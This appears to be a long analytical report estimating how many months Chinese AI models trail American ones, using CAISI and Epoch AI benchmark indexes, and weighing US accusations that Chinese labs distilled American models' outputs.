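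Developers' own scores can overstate how good their models are. Moonshot had reported 65.8% on SWE-bench Verified for the original K2, against 72.5% for Opus 4. Opus 4 also scored lower in CAISI's setup, but it led Kimi K2 Thinking by 10 points, compared with 7 over the original K2 in Moonshot's figures. CAISI has an interest in the results too. Its announcement of the DeepSeek results quoted the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, saying that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." DeepSeek did trail far behind on cybersecurity, but on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, V3.1 scored 89.0% and the best American model 90.2%.

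### Three labs at one level

By the end of 2025, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek had all reached about the same level on Epoch AI's scale, slightly below o3, which OpenAI released in April as the successor to o1.

| Model | Released | ECI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 144.5–148.8 |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | July 2025 | 145.3 | 141.9–148.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 145.1 | 142.8–147.0 |
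| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 144.6 | 141.0–147.2 |

The differences among the three Chinese models are far too small to rank them. CAISI saw Kimi K2 Thinking as a sign of "growing depth in the PRC's AI sector." But the top Chinese score stayed at about 145 from July to December, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the top American score to 154. The three Chinese companies may have stopped at similar scores because they share a limit, such as scarce chips, or because they draw on the same published methods.

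The dates in the table show that China's progress did not depend on DeepSeek alone, at least for later models, although many people credited it to that one exceptional company after R1. DeepSeek's best model before V3.2 was the May update of R1, which scored just under 142. Alibaba reached 145 in July, and it would still have done so if DeepSeek had closed the day after releasing that update.

The other labs depended more on what DeepSeek had published. Without the V2 and V3 papers, Moonshot would have needed a different architecture for K2, and finding one would have taken time and chips. Alibaba would have been less affected, since it had its own attention design and a reasoning model that predated R1, but it would have had to find substitutes for GRPO and the small experts. Nobody can say how many months this would have delayed either company. DeepSeek also could not take back its methods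 once competitors had read about them.

This limits what a developer can gain by keeping a method secret. OpenAI's secrecy about o1 lasted only until another lab developed its own method and published it. Several Chinese labs can now do such work and regularly publish it, so an American company could keep its method secret only if all of them failed or chose not to publish.

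## DeepSeek V4 and the measurement of the lag

DeepSeek released V4 on April 24, 2026, one day after OpenAI released GPT-5.5. By DeepSeek's own test results, the strongest version, V4 Pro, was about as good as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old. CAISI (2026) found it about as good as the original GPT-5, which was eight months old. The six-month difference comes from how DeepSeek and CAISI chose their tests and interpreted the scores.

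### CAISI's nine benchmarks

CAISI tested V4 Pro in five domains. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved, with CAISI's combined score in the last row.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held-out) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
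| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All | Combined score | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics and beat Opus 4.6 on all three contests. It was more than 30 points behind GPT-5.5 on three benchmarks: PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and the security exercises. (CAISI estimated V4's score on the security exercises from a sample of them.)

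Two of those three, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, are held-out benchmarks, meaning their questions are unpublished. Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers spread across the web and can end up in a model's training data. A developer can also practice on very similar problems. In PortBench, which CAISI wrote, the model must rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles in which the model must work out a rule from a few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, which owns ARC-AGI-2, keeps the questions CAISI used private, though a few outside companies may have seen them.

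V4 was 7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software benchmark and 34 points behind on PortBench, the held-out one. A simple explanation for the wider gap is that PortBench is harder and separates the best models from the good ones more clearly. GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, has almost the same pair of scores as V4, 73% and 41%, so the difference is weak evidence that DeepSeek trained on test questions. The scores do show that V4 was well behind at an important kind of software work.

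### From scores to months

Averaging the nine percentages would be a crude way to compare models, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and not every model has taken every test. CAISI instead used item response theory, which psychologists developed for school examinations. The models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the exam questions. The chance that a model solves a task is

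p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. If capability is one unit higher than difficulty, the chance is 73%, and at two units it is 88%. Software searches for the values of θ and δ that best fit the record of successes and failures for 35 models on 16 benchmarks. CAISI gave each of the five domains equal weight.

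It then scaled the capability scores so that a 200-point difference corresponds to a threefold difference in the odds of solving a task, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. V4 is 460 points below GPT-5.5, so its odds on any given task should be about 12 times lower if 200 points means a factor of exactly three, or about 14 times lower if it means a factor of the square root of ten, as in CAISI's later documents.

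If GPT-5.5 solves a task 80% of the time, its odds of success are 4 to 1. Dividing those odds by 14 gives about 0.29 to 1, or a 22% chance, and dividing by 12 gives 25%, so V4 should solve the task roughly a quarter of the time or less. The same difference in capability produces a smaller gap in success rates on very easy and very hard tasks. Where GPT-5.5 succeeds 99% of the time, V4 should succeed about 88% of the time, and where GPT-5.5 succeeds 20% of the time, V4 should succeed less than 2%.

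No benchmark with a measurable difference shows V4's odds of success close to 14 times lower than GPT-5.5's. On PortBench, the odds differ by a factor of about 4.5. Averaging explains much of this discrepancy. If GPT-5.5 solved half of a benchmark's tasks 99% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, V4, with odds 14 times lower, would solve the easy half 88% of the time and the hard half 7% of the time. The averages would be about 75% and 47%, and the odds based on them would differ by a factor of only about three. Averaging is probably not the whole explanation for benchmarks such as FrontierScience, where the two models were five points apart. A single capability score also cannot describe a model that is excellent at mathematics and mediocre at hacking.

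CAISI turned the score into a lag by finding the first American model to reach V4's level. This was GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, eight and a half months before V4. American models gained about 460 points in that time, or more than 50 a month, so V4's statistical margin of error of 28 points amounts to only about two weeks in either direction. The choice of tests can change the estimate by much more.

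### Objections to the eight-month figure

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has its own political agenda. A commenter in *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, points out that two of the largest gaps are on CAISI's private tests. An uncharitable reader could conclude from this that American models do best on tests that only the US government can run.

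That description fits PortBench, but not the other two benchmarks where V4 did badly. CAISI has described the security benchmark as public, and ARC-AGI-2 belongs to a private foundation. The commenter doesn't mention another possible source of bias. When CAISI later tested a Z.ai model, it ran the Chinese models on servers it controlled but reached the American ones through commercial APIs, so the unpublished questions passed through other companies' computers. Nobody has shown that an American developer trained on those questions, but DeepSeek had no opportunity to do so.

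The choice of domains is a more serious problem. Abstract reasoning, which the table measures only with ARC-AGI-2, counts for as much as mathematics, where V4 was close to the top in three contests. Cybersecurity also counts for a fifth of the total. CAISI left out writing, translation and office work, which make up a large part of what people use these models for. Another equally defensible selection could have put V4 several months closer to the frontier.

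CAISI answers that it committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them after seeing where V4 did badly, though an evaluator can still guess beforehand which tests will favor which country. CAISI also used DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's reported score on GPQA-Diamond to check that the model was running properly.

The best check on CAISI's result comes from Epoch AI, which is outside the government. Its ECI gives V4 a score of 149.2 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150.0, which is a tie within the margin of error. The ECI uses a different set of benchmarks, many of them public, so CAISI's result can't be due mainly to its private tests. DeepSeek's more flattering estimate seems to have come mostly from the benchmarks it chose to report.

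Yu Xiaohui, former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, has no reason to favor CAISI but describes a similar pattern. He said that Chinese models were broadly comparable with foreign ones in basic capabilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and tool use, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

However, eight months probably overstated the lag for China as a whole. On the ECI, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, both released earlier in April, scored 150.9 and 151.0, slightly above V4. The margins of error overlap, so V4 may have been just as good, but by the central estimates the best Chinese model was about six months behind.

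V4 did have an advantage in price. CAISI found only one American model of similar ability and cost to compare it with, GPT-5.4 mini, a budget model that OpenAI had released the month before. V4, DeepSeek's flagship, has almost exactly the same ECI score. It was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI could compare costs, and ranged from 53% less expensive to 41% more expensive.

### CAISI's result for GLM-5.2

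Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and described its programming ability as between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7, then two months old, and Opus 4.8, then less than three weeks old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months.

On PortBench, a held-out software test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, compared with 43.8% for V4, 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. On the public SWE-bench Verified, it scored 75.3%, about 6 points below GPT-5.5. A developer who relied on the public benchmark would think GLM-5.2 had nearly caught up with GPT-5.5.

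CAISI's estimate of the lag fell from eight months to six between April and June, but some of that improvement may come from changes in its tests. The results for GLM-5.2 cover four domains instead of five, omitting abstract reasoning, where V4 had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points. CAISI also added a benchmark on exploiting flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Choosing the tests before each evaluation prevents cherry-picking within that evaluation, but it doesn't make evaluations with different tests comparable.

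### Epoch AI's method

Epoch AI's estimates cover a longer period and rest on a similar statistical model. As scaling01 explains, the ECI treats each benchmark as a whole and gives it two numbers: its difficulty, which is the capability needed to score 50%, and a slope, which reflects how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

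The slope lets the index estimate how well each benchmark distinguishes between similar models, since some hardly do. CAISI's version has no slope, but it uses more detailed results, from individual tasks.

For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available and calculates how long ago the leading American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag averaged seven months across all days from 2023 through 2025, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

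The measured lag depends on which American release one counts from, because a Chinese model usually performs better than one American model and worse than the next. DeepSeek's R1, for instance, came out four months after o1-preview, which it beat, but only one month after the full o1, the first American model clearly better than R1. Epoch AI's minimum of four months matches the count from o1-preview. scaling01 recommends reporting both figures, or drawing a trend line through each country's best models and measuring the distance between the lines. A trend line is less sensitive to the date of any one release, but it can hide a sudden change.

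The maximum lag of 14 months dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched GPT-4. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for about a year, and no later model has led for much more than three months. American companies had made little progress beyond GPT-4 by May 2024. DeepSeek's V2, released that month, scored only about three points below the best American model.

In a separate comparison of open-weight and closed models, Epoch AI found that open models were three months behind on average from January 2023 to October 2025, and four months behind from January to May 2026. These figures are often close to a measure of the Chinese lag, since the best open models of 2026 are Chinese, but they use a looser definition of catching up. Epoch AI recalculates the scores on repeated random samples of its benchmark results, and counts an open model as having plausibly caught up if it comes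 out ahead in at least 5% of them. If the open model's best estimate had to be higher, the 2026 figure would be six months instead of four.

Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and because leading American companies sometimes keep their best models from the public. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate is similar. It put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder.

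### Why a 2.7% gap can mean five months

Stanford University's *2026 AI Index Report* describes the gap between the best American and Chinese models as "effectively closed" and puts it at 2.7% in March 2026. This figure and a lag of six or eight months measure different things, so they need not conflict.

Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that the 2.7% gap is between Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which scored 1,503 points on a leaderboard, and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0. That gap is about 40 points. On a leaderboard like Arena's, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, a 40-point lead means voters prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time.

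Ratings of this kind have no natural zero, so the percentage gap between two models depends on where the scale starts. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the gap from 2.7% to 1.6% without changing which answers voters prefer, and subtracting 1,000 would widen it to about 8%. The same problem affects the other scales. V4 was 37% below GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale and 6% below it on the ECI, where Epoch AI arbitrarily set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

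A gap in points can be converted into months by dividing it by the rate at which the leading score is rising. In February 2025, according to Caixin Global, DeepSeek's R1 had 1,400 points and was 0.4% behind OpenAI's o1, which puts o1 at about 1,406. By March 2026 the leading American model had 1,503, a gain of 97 points in 13 months, or between seven and eight points a month. At that rate, a gap of 40 points takes a little over five months to close. The conversion is rough because ratings shift as new models join a leaderboard, but it suggests that Stanford's figure is close to the other estimates. The gap on this measure had also grown since R1, from 0.4% to 2.7%.

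Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, also measures the gap in percentages. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that its estimate had averaged 10–15% over the previous year, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June. The state newspaper China Daily reports that it was about 3% by October, after the release of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. A consistent series like this is good evidence that Chinese models gained on American ones on whatever tests it includes. But a 3% gap does not necessarily take half as long to close as a 6% gap, because the difference in scores shrinks as both countries' models approach 100% on a test, even if one country's models remain far more capable.

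Very hard tests have the opposite problem, because nobody scores well. Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work from a company that sells training data and evaluations, has a top score of 10.8%, by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The best Chinese model, a preview of Tencent's Hy4, scored 1.6%, V4.1 Flash scored 1.2% and Kimi K3 scored zero. The gap at the top is just 9 percentage points, although the American model succeeded almost seven times as often. (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra managed only 4.8%, so the test may particularly suit Anthropic's models.)

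### The newest readings

The next table applies Epoch AI's one-point rule to scores Epoch AI published in September 2026. It includes Chinese models that set a national record on release and gives each one's lag on that day, measured from both starting points.

| Chinese model | Released | ECI | Months since the last American leader it matched | Months since the first American leader clearly above it |
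|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 4.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | July 2025 | 144.8 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.3 | 4.4 |

(Some scores differ slightly from those given earlier for 2025, because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as it adds benchmarks.)

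In the September data, Kimi K3 had the highest Chinese score, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest American score, at 162.5. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, released in early August, scored 156.4, and an updated V4 Pro from the middle of that month scored 155.2. V4 had gained six points in less than four months, about as much as the American frontier gains in five.

Small differences in score can move these lags by more than a month. If Kimi K3 had scored a quarter of a point higher, it would have counted as matching OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, and its two lags would have been 4.4 and 2.8 months. The margin of error on its score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, so a quarter of a point is far too small a difference for Epoch AI to measure.

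The choice of index matters even more. On the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models for business customers, scaling01 found that Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind at its release. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of that index. Extending the trends, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones on it in late 2027 but not on the ECI. A company choosing a programming assistant might reasonably prefer the Artificial Analysis figure. The ECI is a better guide to whether China can replicate an American model's full range of abilities, because it depends less on a few popular kinds of task.

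### Whether the lag is shrinking

The lag in months has risen and fallen since R1 without a clear long-term trend. It fell from 14 months in May 2024 to about four in January 2025, grew to between six and eight by the following winter, and fell to about five with Kimi K3. People who looked only at the first half of 2026 saw China catching up quickly, but comparing January 2025 with July 2026 shows little change. The Decoder noted a similar disagreement in the spring, when CAISI's chart showed the gap widening and Artificial Analysis's showed it holding steady.

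All of these figures measure the lag on the day a Chinese company released a new model, and the lag grows by a day every day until the next release. By September 1, with Kimi K3 still the best Chinese model on the ECI, its lags had risen to nearly seven months and six months. American companies then moved further ahead. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's new model a score of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a 164.

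If no newer Chinese model has passed Kimi K3's score, the lag in early December 2026 is at least nine months, counting from the release of GPT-5.4 Pro in March. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also warned of a lag of up to nine months, citing the chip controls and the American crackdown on distillation. Nine months is probably too pessimistic an estimate of the present lag, since V4.1 Flash and other Chinese models have come out since the summer, and Bloomberg Intelligence's figures suggest they are better than their predecessors.

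About six months is a reasonable estimate of the current lag, though four and eight are both plausible. The lag has been roughly steady since early 2025, and the evidence does not support confident claims that it is disappearing or growing. Most estimates of two months or less rely on benchmarks that developers chose themselves or on indexes that cover a narrow range of tasks.

The gap in capability can grow, though, even if the lag in months stays steady. According to Epoch AI, the American frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, so six months of American progress now amounts to about seven points instead of three. The 14-month lag of May 2024 corresponded to a gap of about three points, while the six-month lag of late April 2026 corresponded to nearly 11. In *On Kimi K3*,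 Zvi Mowshowitz put Kimi K3 at least four months behind, with six as his best guess, and said of the shorter lag that "the months are denser now."

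## Chinese training on the outputs of American models

Chinese companies match American models after about six months, but they can still collect those models' answers and train on them. American companies and officials have accused six Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. If the answers supplied most of the Chinese models' abilities, the six-month lag is poor evidence of how quickly a major power could replicate an American model on its own.

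### What a student model gains

Distillation once had a narrower meaning. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google described a method in which the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Training minimizes

−Σ_t Σ_v p_T(v) log p_S(v)

where t runs over the positions in a text, v runs over the vocabulary, and p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that teacher and student give to token v at that position. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" the teacher gives "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 8%. The student learns both numbers, and so learns which wrong answer is the most tempting.

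An API customer normally receives only the text the teacher wrote. The customer can then train the student to give each token y_t of that text a high probability, which means minimizing

−Σ_t log p_S(y_t)

Nathan Lambert, who helps build the open Olmo models in the United States, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that training on another model's outputs is better described as training on synthetic data than as distillation. The 2015 distillation method doesn't work through an API because it needs the teacher model's probabilities, which the customer never sees.

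Text alone can still teach a lot, especially if it includes the teacher's reasoning. A student model can imitate the steps of a mathematics solution, but it learns little about how to solve the problem from the final answer alone. When DeepSeek trained a mid-sized Qwen model on solutions that included R1's reasoning, the model did far better at contest mathematics than it had with reinforcement learning alone. American companies therefore have a reason to hide their models' full reasoning, and Lambert thinks fear of distillation is probably why Google stopped showing Gemini's. A lab can also use a strong model to clean up training text, grade answers or write exercises.

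The gains from reinforcement learning are harder to copy from another model's outputs, because reinforcement learning uses the trained model's own attempts, and another model's answers don't show what it tends to get wrong. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, describes distilled data as a "cold start" that helps a model solve its first few problems of a given kind. Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, thinks the harder part is building varied tasks and reliable graders that the model cannot trick. A lab that trains on another model's answers also still needs chips, a base model and the software to run a large training cluster.

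### The accusations

Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes distillation as widespread in the post-training of this year's frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of American AI companies, considers distillation authorized when a company uses its own models or has a license that permits it. The Chinese companies are accused of distilling without permission. American developers' terms of service have long barred customers from using outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

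OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models soon after R1 came out in January 2025. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of this (Michigan Public, 2026), but neither he nor OpenAI published it. That April, *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on China, called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation.

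On February 12, 2026, OpenAI wrote to the same committee that DeepSeek was continuing its "efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to Taipei Times (2026). In a passage quoted by Defense One (2026), OpenAI claimed to have evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts" at distillation. Evidence that DeepSeek attempted distillation would not show how much its models improved as a result.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on February 23, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. DeepSeek was responsible for over 150,000 of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and MiniMax for over 13 million. DeepSeek sought Claude's reasoning, grades for other answers, and politically safe replies to sensitive questions. The other two mostly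 sought programming and the use of software tools. Anthropic traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and saw the company redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

The White House's science office issued a memo on April 23 accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. The memo named no companies, but a State Department cable soon named the same three that Anthropic had, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*. The day before the memo, a House committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of offenders and authorize sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In June, Trump told senior officials to work with companies on protecting advanced models from theft and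 copying, Government Executive (2026) reported.

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list of accused companies, and said that the six companies had extracted "billions of tokens" from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation was the "critical core" of the companies' development work.

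Some of the advisory's dates are inconsistent. The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. At least eight came out after R1, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after that period, in August and September 2025. The agencies may have meant DeepSeek's later updates, since the company revised R1 in May 2025 and V3 several times that year. In that case, most of the list has no bearing on the original V3 and R1, the models that surprised people in January 2025.

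The agencies also called the $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. The figure does exclude data costs, as DeepSeek said at the time, but buying a model's answers is cheap. At an illustrative $15 per million tokens, a billion tokens would cost $15,000. The omission would matter more if one counted what DeepSeek would have spent to produce equally good data itself.

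The two House committees that investigated American companies' use of Chinese models also investigated unauthorized distillation. They found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) of November 20. The committees drew partly on the September advisory, so their finding is not fully independent of it. But the House Committee on Homeland Security also received classified briefings and attached a classified annex, so the government may well have better evidence than it has published.

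### Replies from China, and the case for efficiency

China's foreign ministry called the September accusations "groundless" and attributed the country's progress to scientific and technological self-reliance, according to Osmonbekov. The Chinese embassy had called the April memo "pure slander," according to the headline of PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns*.

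DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly answered Anthropic's accusations when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. DeepSeek had addressed the question earlier, in the version of its R1 paper that Nature published in September 2025. The company said that it trained V3's base model on text from web pages and e-books, that some of those pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it had not added such answers deliberately. This denial covers only pretraining, and deliberate distillation would be most useful in post-training.

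Some analysts credit efficiency instead. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group told Osmonbekov that Chinese labs had found ways to cut the computation needed for attention by an order of magnitude. That helps explain why Chinese models cost so little to run, but it explains their abilities less well, because a model still has to learn programming or physics from data.

There are also reasons to doubt that Chinese labs are much more inventive than American ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that many of the biggest advances, including reasoning models, came from companies with a lot of computing power, and would expect labs with little of it to innovate more slowly. Just Security concludes that China's gains "did not rest on engineering alone." That seems right, but a lab can pursue both efficiency and distillation, and a shortage of chips gives it reason to.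 Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power, since the teacher model's owner supplies the chips that produce the data.

### How much the outputs explain

Lambert guesses that each exchange Anthropic counted contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. The last column gives a rough comparison of the resulting totals with 15 trillion tokens, about the amount used to pretrain DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.

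| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens | Share of 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–3.75 billion | 0.01–0.03% |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | 0.2–0.6% |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | 0.9–2.2% |

Post-training data is a fairer comparison than these shares, which make the campaigns look trivial, because post-training uses much less data and a good example counts for more. Lambert's team used about 20 billion tokens to fine-tune Olmo 3. Moonshot's exchanges would amount to two to four times that, and MiniMax's to more than six times. Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. That may be slightly too dismissive, since DeepSeek's main fine-tuning set for R1 had only about 800,000 examples, but many of the exchanges were for grading and political rewriting rather than for teaching new skills. Anthropic could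 count only the traffic it detected on its own service, so the totals across all American companies must be higher.

A large volume of answers doesn't guarantee a large improvement. Researchers have often found that training a student model on a particular teacher model's outputs makes it worse, according to Interconnects. Lambert adds in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. He also thinks distillation matters less than it used to, because labs now do so much reinforcement learning after the imitation stage. Z.ai, for example, followed GLM-5's supervised training with separate rounds of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general use, according to Interconnects.

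The most specific dispute is about Kimi K3. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot trained it on "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has made the same accusation. Lambert replies that Fable 5 appeared too late to have had much effect on K3. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model shows that a company can start collecting answers within a day, so the timing doesn't rule out some late fine-tuning. It does make it unlikely that Fable 5 was the source of most of K3's ability. The same objection applies to a suggestion by the security company Graphistry, reported in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, that Z.ai distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 was less than three weeks old when GLM-5.2 came out. (Z.ai did not respond to Axios.)

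Held-out tests offer another kind of evidence, because a model that has only imitated another on familiar tasks should do well on public benchmarks and worse on unfamiliar problems. DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 fit this pattern on CAISI's two software tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini does too, but it may also be distilled, since American companies routinely distill their large models into small ones. The pattern therefore can't distinguish a distilled model from one that is simply weaker.

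The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that weakness at hacking is a more distinctive sign of training on Claude's answers. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with hacking, so Claude's public answers would contain few good examples for another model to learn from. Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks but scored 32% on a test of exploiting flaws in Chrome, compared with 76% for the leading American models. This explanation is plausible, but Moonshot may also have put less effort into hacking than into programming.

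In April, however, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) tested models on ten hacking scenarios built around unpublished vulnerabilities, including one that let an attacker take over accounts at a large American bank. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus both did better than Opus 4.6, the model their developers had allegedly distilled. Ten scenarios are a small sample, Anthropic's safeguards may have held Opus back, and both Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 beat GLM-5.1. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the White House's statement the same month that such copies "do not replicate the full performance of the original."

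A student model can surpass its teacher because imitation is only the first stage of its post-training. It can learn from several teachers, and reinforcement learning can then improve it beyond all of them. Lambert points out that Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Opus, and attributes this largely to distillation from internal versions of Opus. If Z.ai did start from Claude's answers, it must have done a lot of successful work of its own afterward.

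Anthropic says Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models' capabilities. The evidence supports this for the early post-training of some models, particularly in programming and agent tasks, but it doesn't support the agencies' stronger claim that distillation is the core of Chinese AI development. Both sides have interests in this dispute. Anthropic competes with these companies and favors chip controls, while Lambert builds open models and Beren's company also distills from other developers' models.

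### If American companies cut off access

A Chinese lab that lost access would need another source of first examples. Beren suggests having the model attempt each problem many times and training it on the correct answers. Suppose a model the size of V3 solves a type of problem in one attempt out of 100, and its developer wants 800,000 correct solutions. The developer would need 80 million attempts, or 800 billion tokens if each attempt takes 10,000. At two operations per active parameter per token, this is about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than 2% of V3's pretraining. The share of chip time would be higher, because chips usually work less efficiently when generating text than when training. This method also needs problems whose answers software can check, so it would help less with legal writing than with mathematics.

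Human experts are another source. Beren points out that American labs pay companies such as Scale and Mercor for experts' written solutions, and sees no reason why Chinese experts couldn't provide the same. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill*, by a writer who visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026, describes a less developed market in China, where one team had tried Chinese data vendors and found their work poor. The writer considers this fairly easy to solve, and expects an API cutoff to cause a "temporary setback," mainly for independent labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Alibaba and ByteDance can draw on data from their other businesses. After the essay appeared, the agencies accused Alibaba of distillation too, so labs with such data evidently still have reason to distill. The House committees also found that American firms help supply training data to Chinese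 developers, which an API cutoff would not stop.

Labs can also train on the outputs of Chinese open-weight models, but this helps only labs that are behind those models. The leading Chinese lab would have to develop on its own any skill that only American models had. Lambert considers distillation most useful in this situation, when a lab enters a new field such as advanced physics. Nobody has published a good estimate of the delay in months. Each of these substitutes takes time or scarce chips, but none requires a scientific breakthrough, so a reasonable guess is that the lag would grow by a few weeks to a few months, mostly in newly developed skills.

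Chinese labs are unlikely to be cut off completely from the outputs of American models as long as American companies sell API access. An analyst quoted in SecurityWeek said the American labs could more easily tell distillation from legitimate requests if they shared information. Lambert, writing in Interconnects, thinks that stopping distillation entirely is almost impossible and that restricting chips would have a much larger effect.

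There is little sign so far that the crackdown has slowed Chinese labs. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash appeared in the autumn, and Lambert was discussing Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on a podcast by October 25. The main evidence that the crackdown has started to work is The Information's November report that American labs' restrictions were hurting Chinese developers. Models released this autumn could still have been trained on answers collected before the defenses improved, so any real slowdown should appear in 2027. It will be hard to tell whether the crackdown or the new limits on renting chips abroad caused it, because those limits will take hold in the same months and the start-ups with the least data of their own probably also have the fewest chips.

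## Claude Mythos Preview and the Chinese models that followed it

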